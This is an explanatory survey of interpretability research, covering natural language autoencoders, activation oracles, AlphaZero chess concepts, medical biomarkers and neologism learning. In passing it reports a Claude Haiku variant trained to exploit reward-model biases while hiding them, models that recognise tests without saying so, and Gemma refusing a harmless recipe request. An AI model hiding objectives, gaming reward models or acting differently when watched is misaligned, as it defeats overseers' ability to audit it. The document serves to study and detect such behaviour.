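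The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In the versions for open-weight models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors get more reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

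### The source of the words

The loss favours any text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not a person could read it. The first verbalizers were plain copies of the studied model. They had never received an activation in place of a word, and they produced nonsense.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to write Claude's answer from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the answer. This stage alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

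Claude saw the text but never the activation, so it had to guess what the activation held. The instructions suggested types of feature to consider, such as unfinished syntax, genre, tone and the direction of an argument, and required the last item to describe the end of the passage. One passage, about a purge at the Korean court, broke off inside the word "Joseon". Claude's list included the dynasty's unfinished name, the sequence of political events and the formal style of a chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

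The style of these answers, short paragraphs with topic headings, persisted through the rest of training. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a penalty that helps preserve it. The penalty adds to the loss the difference between the verbalizer's current probabilities for each next token and those it had just after the warm start. The verbalizer can still change its wording, but only where the gain in reconstruction outweighs the penalty.

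In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up, so the reconstruction objective did not favor English in those runs. A finished NLA produces English because researchers started it with English and penalized departures from it.

Information could also be hidden in text that looks readable, for instance in the order of the paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the text's meaning rather than its exact form.

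Free text can use a whole phrase to describe a concept that has no name, although some researchers prefer to invent new words. But a model may be unable to put some of its information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a planted trigger for bad behaviour, which a model might not be able to describe even though other methods can detect it.

### Tests on Claude models

Some of the evidence for NLAs comes from editing their explanations. For the couplet about "grab it", NLA explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit at the line break, in keeping with the earlier evidence of planned rhymes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They added a multiple of the difference between the two results,

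Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original)

to the model's activation at the line break. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common new endings. One line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other completions were barely coherent.

A vector built from the word "mouse" might promote that word regardless of what the model had planned. A second edit avoids this problem. When asked for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones, Claude nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanations and steered the model with the resulting difference. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector.

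Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think the result supports a weaker conclusion. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The activation could hold a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the edit would have the same effect in each case. The experiment is also fragile, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

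The case of the Russian replies is more convincing because the final check did not involve the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where the model replied in Russian, the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each answered in a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

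This English description led the researchers to suspect a fault that nobody had thought to look for: training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

### The hidden-objective audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training). Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly score such recipes higher.

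An AI agent had to find the reason for the odd behaviour, and it succeeded if it showed that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

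SAEs did not reliably help. Their features picked out individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA's explanations sometimes described a habit as one of the "known reward model biases", and a few named the Oxford study. The researchers had trained the SAE and the NLA on the same generic text, which did not include the invented documents.

The comparison is not quite even, because both halves of the NLA began as copies of the altered model, which had already been trained on the documents, while the SAE learned its dictionary from generic text. The verbalizer may have decoded "reward model bias" from the activation, or it may have detected only a chocolate recipe and filled in the rest from its own training. An auditor can use the clue either way, but only the first case would show that the activation contained the concept.

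The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When the agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The hidden idea had an English name that appeared throughout those documents, so the audit does not test whether an NLA can describe a concept that has no English name.

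Anthropic also uses NLAs to detect when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. The explanations suggested such recognition in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The rate rose and fell as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing, and it tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they point out that a state that tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. The experiments therefore do not show that "the model believes this is a test" is the right name for the state.

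### True and false claims

NLA explanations contain many errors, which researchers can count when the claims are about the input text. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about a named entity and 24% of claims about a specific detail. The explanation for a passage on Korean history correctly mentioned historical records of the Joseon dynasty but also named a source that did not appear in the passage.

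Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to read for themes, and to give more weight to a claim that recurs at neighbouring tokens. When they deleted individual claims, removing a true one harmed reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were true. The share of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, when it should have fallen if training strongly favoured true ones.

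Deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that this ordering reflects closeness in activation space, not truth. They imagine a two-part explanation: an activation responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it represents a decision to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to locate the activation. If so, replacing the second part with an estimate of the reader's social class could leave the score unchanged, even though the explanation would now be wrong about what the activation does.

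Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by reversing them. For a claim c in an explanation z, the test measures the drop

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

where r is the quality of reconstruction, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. In a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, r was 0.84 on average. Yet only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims affected the reconstruction noticeably. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the general subject carries most of the score.

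Dingeto also found that the activations held much less information about specific facts than about the general subject. This helps explain the invented details, because Claude's summaries taught the verbalizer to write specific descriptions, with quotations, even when the activation doesn't contain the specifics.

### Starting from false descriptions

In August 2026, researchers tested how much the final explanations depend on Claude's summaries. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

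For one version, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. The sentence had disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total. It was the same for every activation, so it didn't help the reconstructor, and it used up part of the 150-token limit.

For another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, for example by comparing an unfinished list to the city's merchant networks. The references to Carthage took slightly longer to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned the city, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned Carthage, neither with any affection, and one of those was referring to Carthage College.

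The last version started from false descriptions. The researchers told Claude to identify each passage's important features and then write nonsense related to them but entirely untrue. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the NLA's claims were plausible, meaning accurate about the text.

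| | Ordinary summaries | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the NLA that started from false descriptions reconstructed almost as well as the ordinary NLA, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Training made its claims very slightly more truthful and made the ordinary NLA's claims less truthful.

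Together, these experiments show that reconstruction can remove text that doesn't vary with the activation, or that takes up space better used for something else. It is much less able to remove a false statement that varies with the activation in a regular way. If the verbalizer always wrote "cats" about texts on dogs and "dogs" about texts on cats, the reconstructor could learn to read each word as the other.

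More generally, let π be any reversible rewriting of texts. If the verbalizer writes π(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor reverses the rewriting before it does anything else, then

R(π⁻¹(π(z))) = R(z)

The estimated activation and the loss are both identical. Names in a causal model have the same weakness, since interventions can't detect whether "same" and "different" have been consistently swapped. Paraphrasing wouldn't expose the swap either, because a reconstructor that reads "cats" as dogs could read "felines" as dogs too. In practice, such a swap is harder to make because both models already know English. The false descriptions removed much of that difficulty by teaching the models a misleading way of writing from the start, and the penalty for changing style would then have helped keep them writing that way.

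But the NLA may not have learned such a code. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and those words may account for most of the reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. If the same applies here, the false claims were mostly filler that training for reconstruction did not remove. Researchers could test this by swapping the false claims between explanations while leaving the quoted words in place. The FVE would hardly change if the claims were filler, and would fall if they carried information.

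Dingeto found private codes in artificial data, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor relied on some false wording. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. The share of these coded statements that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. The same substitution would be a useful check on any NLA, because the new reconstructor would not have learned the original's conventions.

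An explanation can reconstruct an activation well even if its writer never saw the activation. In tests on maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote NLA-style explanations from the problem statements alone, and the best of ten attempts reconstructed the activation about as well as the real verbalizer's text did.

The August experiments used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's configuration. Even their ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, though the judges and instructions differed. True wording might help reconstruction more in a larger model, but nobody has reported the same experiment on one. The two NLAs give little sign of such an effect, since the one for Opus 4.6 made more accurate claims but had a lower FVE, about 0.61 against 0.70.

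Researchers can also reward accuracy directly. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B with an extra reward for claims that match the source text. The names in its explanations became more accurate, and the explanations kept the information used for reconstruction. The reward depends on exact matches with the text, so it cannot check a claim about what the model intends.

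Dingeto instead changed the model under study, training it so that a simple linear classifier could read chosen content from its activations. In Pythia-160M, the classifier ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. The classifier provides a check that doesn't depend on the verbalizer, but only for content chosen in advance, so it again relies on a fixed list.

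### Activation oracles

A researcher who already has a question can ask an activation oracle. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations together with a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and answer in English. The roughly one million training examples included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predictions of the words before or after an activation. The models learned from the known answers rather than from reconstruction.

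Oracles can find information that isn't in the input text. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. Without training on activations from these models, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But it often guessed wrong, and it answered even when its confidence was low.

A question put to an oracle can suggest the answer. If researchers had asked one whether Claude represented the user as Russian, it could have answered yes because that was plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite this as a reason to trust the unprompted NLA explanations more. When they trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points. Researchers can at least see and reword an oracle's question, but to test the influence of an NLA's warm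 start they have to train another NLA.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found that 49% of the oracle's answers were too vague or generic to be informative. Other answers were specific but wrong. For example, while a model was working out how to arrange plates around a table, the oracle mentioned the letters of "BANANA".

They also tested whether the oracle's answers depended on the model's internal state. They gave a model pairs of logic and maths problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, and inserted the same words into its reasoning on both. The oracle received activations from those words and a question about whether the model lacked information. It gave the same classification for both problems in 53 of 54 pairs. On questions about topics that Chinese models censor, an oracle with no activations did as well as one with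 them, or better, because it had already learned the facts.

Some of the poor results came from the scoring. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "no" to everything. On one test of whether a model was merely agreeing with its user, this gave 50% accuracy, no better than chance. But ranking cases by the oracle's relative preference for "yes" put a positive case above a negative one 83% of the time.

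Bauer and colleagues improved the training questions by using Claude to write questions about a later part of a model's reasoning that the earlier text did not give away. The new oracles' answers were less vague but still contained fabricated details. For the secret words, sampling ten answers and accepting one only when at least 80% agreed raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of cases met that threshold. Agreement is less reassuring when the question suggests an answer, because all ten samples may follow it.

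Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use one model to recover the source text from an activation and a second, unmodified model to answer the question from that text. The question can no longer influence how the activation is read, and a researcher can inspect the recovered text before trusting the answer. The method recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best earlier method, and up to 9 points more of the detail. But because it is trained to recover source text, it is poorly suited to finding a secret word or an objective that the text never mentions.

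## Chess concepts that had no human name

Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles produce English descriptions, which can miss anything these tools can't express in words. But a person can learn a concept from examples and try to apply it to new cases without anyone naming it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They searched AlphaZero for ideas that the best human players lacked, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters. They published a revised account in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

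An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted from AlphaZero's activations, although the network had never seen a human game. A search for known concepts can't find ones that people lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another strong chess network. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts, or they may store familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

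### From a preferred line to a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to explore possible lines of play and picks the most promising. Schut and colleagues turned its preferences into candidate concepts in four steps:

1. They took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 rating points apart, enough for the stronger to score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions where the two preferred different moves, because these were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.
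2. From each position, they took the line that the search preferred and one or more inferior lines. They skipped pairs that the search rated about equally, since the choice between those could be arbitrary.
3. They recorded the network's activations at every position along each line.
4. They looked for a sparse direction v along which the preferred line scored at least as high as the inferior one at every step.

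The last step is an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for all t ≤ T

Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and inferior lines, and T is the length of the lines. As in a sparse autoencoder, keeping ‖v‖₁ small pushes most entries of v to zero. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. An all-zero v satisfies the constraints, so a useful search also has to exclude it. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

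For example, suppose a layer has two neurons. The preferred line produces the activations (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the inferior line produces (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The direction (1, 0) separates them because the preferred line scores higher at both steps, 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step, where the preferred line scores 2 and the inferior line scores 3. The direction (1, 0.5) also works, but it uses a second neuron unnecessarily.

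Schut and colleagues added inferior lines that branched off later from the preferred one. This ruled out more directions and made the remaining one less likely to mix several ideas.

The researchers chose the layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. For each set of games, they counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, the activations covered 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In layer 23, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions were no more varied in AlphaZero's games, so the difference arose inside the network. This difference suggested where to look, but the number of directions doesn't measure the number of ideas.

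Each of these layers has 16,384 neurons, and the lines from one position supply far fewer constraints, so some direction will nearly always separate those lines, even if it means nothing in any other position. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their candidates had this problem or represented familiar concepts, so they filtered them in two ways.

### The teachability and novelty filters

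The first filter tests whether a candidate concept can be taught. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, so learning one should help someone solve new problems. For each candidate, they collected other positions, which they call prototypes, where the same direction separated AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one. They split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.

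The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but rarely chose the same move as the final version on the prototypes. The measure of agreement was

overlap(s, t) = (1/|X|) Σ_{x∈X} 1[s and t choose the same move at x]

where s is the student, t is the teacher and X is a set of prototypes. Schut and colleagues used the latest version whose overlap with the teacher was below 0.2. They then trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for each move on the training prototypes, by minimising

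loss = Σ_{x∈X_train} KL(π_t(x), π_s(x))

Here π_t(x) and π_s(x) are the two sets of probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets are identical. Finally, the researchers measured the overlap again on the test prototypes.

Copying a stronger player on any positions would probably improve a student, so a control student learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The students that learned from prototypes improved more than the control on unseen prototypes of the same concept. After 50 passes through a small training set, they reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary training.

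However, these students also improved more on random positions than the control student did, so part of their advantage may have come from prototypes being better chess lessons in general. A comparison with prototypes of a different concept would separate the two effects better than random positions can.

The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter then tested whether AlphaZero's games described the remaining directions better than human games did. For each set of games, Schut and colleagues extracted the main directions in the activations, u₁, u₂ and so on, using singular value decomposition. They rebuilt the concept vector v as closely as possible from the first k of them. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

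novelty = min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ^human‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ^AZ‖²

The coefficients βᵢ and γᵢ are the values that give the closest match. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the main direction in human games is (1, 0) and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). With k = 1, the human direction leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64 and AlphaZero's leaves 0.6² = 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

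The novelty score compares the games people play with the games AlphaZero plays, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could count as novel. The candidate concepts also came from AlphaZero's lines, which gives its games an advantage in reconstructing them. One check would be to score concepts that players already have names for, such as king safety, and see how many pass as novel.

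### The grandmaster study

The four grandmasters were among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players and held current or former world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

The players solved four puzzles per concept in the first phase, saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines in the second, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts in the third. They had a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts and summarised their reasoning in each phase. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's solution.

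Schut and colleagues say that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the puzzles from the first phase twice. The scores come from about 24 to 31 different puzzles per player:

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

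The published table gives the fourth player's improvement as 6%, which doesn't match the counts. Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before teaching and 47% afterwards. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But the concepts produced eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which still suggests an improvement, but much less conclusively.

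The bigger weakness is that Schut and colleagues describe no human control group. They acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may have taught the players to look for strange, slow moves in general, but reasonably argue that players this strong already do. Still, a player who had worked out what kind of answer the puzzles required might also jump from 0 to 5. Since each player studied different concepts, the researchers could have also tested each player on another player's concepts. A larger gain on the studied concepts would have been evidence that the player had learned something specific to them.

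### A detour by a bishop

Schut and colleagues illustrate one concept with two positions. In the first, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, which follows the usual advice to bring out pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop to g5, where Black could attack it by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreated to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

The detour's only lasting effect was to move Black's pawn to h6, which left Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, AlphaZero's line gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points of material for six by the usual count. White is better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but lost if it isn't.

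In the second position, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move. In one continuation, this prepares White to sacrifice the pawn in front of its king, which opens the position at a bad time for Black. The grandmaster missed both ideas in the first phase and later described the plan in the second position as "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from none of four puzzles to two of four.

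The researchers put the concept into words only afterwards. They wrote that it seems to use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving piece placement. They also calculated its relation to concepts that already had names, and found links to gaining space and recapturing material. They conceded that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. They summarised another concept just as loosely, as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

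These descriptions are poor labels. The first would fit many strong moves and wouldn't lead anyone to put the bishop on g5. The concept may be precise but hard to express, or the direction may group positions that have little in common. Researchers could test this by giving one group of players only the description and another only the examples. If only the examples helped, the players who saw them would have learned something the description left out.

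### Transfer as a test

A low label score may mean that the concept is missing or only that the words for it are. Testing whether a learner can transfer what it learned to new cases avoids this ambiguity. If the learner improves on new cases after seeing only examples, those examples must contain something usable, whether or not it has a name. A familiar but misleading name can't raise the learner's score either, because the learner never sees a name.

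*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes the chess concepts as "alien, but learnable". The student networks are better evidence that the concepts can be learned than the grandmasters are, because the experiment with the networks had a control. The grandmaster study is too small to establish that people can learn them.

Finding the best move is also an indirect test, since a player might find it by careful calculation without having learned the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test. A person would learn a chess concept by discussing examples with the model and taking its quizzes, then predict whether the concept applies to new positions. This would show whether the person had learned the model's concept, even in positions where the best move is obvious for other reasons.

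The method worked partly because chess has clear outcomes. AlphaZero supplied both the lessons and the correct answers, so a player who found an equally good alternative move would have been marked wrong. This is tolerable in chess because AlphaZero is so strong and its moves lead to wins and losses that anyone can check. With a model that recommends medical treatments or judges essays, students could learn its mistakes just as effectively and get high scores for repeating them.

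Schut and colleagues supplied no list of concepts, but they still made choices that limited what the search could find. They decided which lines of play to contrast and which layers to search. They assumed that a sparse linear direction could represent each concept, and that a single concept explained each plan. They recognise that a plan may involve several concepts and that some concepts may be stored non-linearly.

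The teachability filter is the most restrictive of these choices. Some of the candidates it discarded were probably familiar concepts or accidents of a single position. But it would also have discarded any real concept that was too hard to learn from a small set of examples, and those concepts might be the furthest from human chess. The finding that players improved on most of the concepts they studied therefore applies only to concepts that had already passed this filter.

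### Tests on patients

Medical researchers have since used interpretability to look for unexpected signals, though with different methods and without teaching experts from examples. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and found that nine features accounted for most of the model's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, although the researchers had expected chemical marks on the DNA to matter most.

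They tested the idea by building a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. On 25 people from a separate study, it scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers based on two previously reported types of signal scored about 0.55. This resembles the teachability test, with the simple classifier as the student. But the sample was so small that the true score could plausibly be from 0.56 to 0.95. The discovery also needed no new vocabulary, because it connected Alzheimer's to fragment length, which cancer researchers already measured.

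Goodfire adds that fragment length might reflect the disease or something about how the data were collected. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, see this as a general limit of interpretability, because it explains a model that may itself be wrong about the world. They cite a study of models that predicted the paths of planets accurately without learning Newton's laws. A concept from such a model could help a student predict orbits and still be bad physics, whereas a chess concept needs no justification beyond reliably helping players win.

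Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, test for transfer on a much larger scale, using abdominal scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. They trained sparse autoencoders on numerical representations of these data and obtained 4,285 features. At the first hospital, 397 of the features predicted at least one later disease, and there were 4,463 significant associations in total. When they applied the same features, unchanged, to patients elsewhere, 74% of the associations held up at a second site, and 55% of those based on scans and reports held up at a third, in another state.

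As in the chess study, most of this testing doesn't depend on a name. The program can measure a feature in a new patient and check its prediction whether or not the feature's description is right. Nearly half of the high-risk imaging concepts were not consistently documented in the radiology reports. Some may be signs radiologists don't recognise, but others may be familiar signs they don't usually write down. A feature also had to predict a diagnosis that hospitals already record, so the filter would discard a sign of a disease nobody has defined.

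Teaching could help distinguish signs that experts overlook from signs they notice but don't mention. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* describes a network that identifies a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists can't do better than chance. Because each patient's sex is known, researchers could show ophthalmologists labelled photographs chosen to illustrate one of the network's features, then test them on new photographs. A control group would study labelled photographs chosen at random. If only the first group improved, its members would have learned to see something in the retina that they had missed, even if they couldn't describe it.

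## Inventing new words for machine concepts

If ophthalmologists learned to see a new pattern in the retina, they would have no word for it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words, or neologisms, for such cases. A neologism could name a machine concept that people need to learn, or a human concept that they want a machine to follow.

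Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. Some concepts belong only to people, some only to machines, and even those that seem shared probably differ on close inspection. Their example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. It surprised top players, and AlphaGo may have chosen it because of a general pattern that no person had noticed.

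A useful word also needs the right level of abstraction. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, and "thing" is too general to convey much. Explanations of a network can fail in the same two ways. A full record of its calculations is exact but unreadable, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too general to predict a move. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer calls for a complete map of a model's circuits with the example of the worm *C. elegans*. They say biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm and still don't understand it in any meaningful way.

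Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also argue that familiar labels encourage confirmation bias, because researchers hope to find human-like concepts in networks. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activation correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call the neuron's concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it overlaps with human sentiment but probably isn't the same. The new name is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show where the two concepts differ.

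### Training a single embedding

Neologism learning gives a language model a new word in four steps:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary, with an embedding copied from an existing word.
2. Put the token in ordinary prompts, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer."
3. Pair each prompt with a preferred response that shows the concept and a rejected one that doesn't.
4. Adjust the new embedding to make the preferred responses more likely, and keep the rest of the model frozen.

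Adding a new word leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained 4,096 numbers per word in Mistral 7B, compared with 3.4 million for a common form of light fine-tuning.

A follow-up to the position paper, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, used a loss that can be written as

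loss = −log σ(β(Δ_c − Δ_r)) − log σ(βΔ_c)

Δ_c is how much the log probability of the preferred response has risen since training began, and Δ_r is the same for the rejected response. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes. The first term rewards a wider gap between the responses, but the gap can widen even when both become less likely. The second term discourages this. With β at 0.2, the loss starts at 1.39. If Δ_c is 5 and Δ_r is −5, it falls to 0.44. If they are −5 and −15, the gap is just as wide, but the loss is 1.44, slightly worse than before training.

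The position paper reports three small experiments with Google's Gemma. In one, a new word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. On the test questions, Gemma never met these limits when the request used "ensure" but met them much more often with the new word.

The second word was meant to produce more varied responses. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten attempts 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number within 100 attempts was only about 20%. The new word made its guesses more varied and sharply raised the chance of success.

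Gemma learned a human concept from each of these two words. The third, good_M, was meant to capture Gemma's own idea of a good response. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each question, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the preferred and rejected examples. Responses to requests for "extremely good_M" answers then averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's own scoring, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". Gemma wrote an effusive good_M recipe for tiramisu, but when asked for the opposite, it refused and mentioned hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among the responses Gemma scored lowest.

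The difference between the scores is modest, partly because Gemma gives most responses a 4. The experiment also didn't compare the new word with the plain English word "good", so it doesn't show that the new word was needed. A researcher could have read the lowest-scored responses and found that Gemma tends to give refusals low scores.

### Asking the model what a word means

In the follow-up, Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma-3-4B to explain its new words, a method they call self-verbalization. They requested ten synonyms for a word they had trained on single-sentence answers. The output falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" as a synonym.

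Hewitt and colleagues then put "lack" in the new word's place, as in "Give me a lack answer." The average response length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For the tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, followed by "Repeat." The word also shortened responses from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that can replace another in a prompt to the model, even though the two seem unrelated to a person.

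This substitution test, which they call plug-in evaluation, measures how much of the trained behaviour a description reproduces:

score = (x − base) / (training − base)

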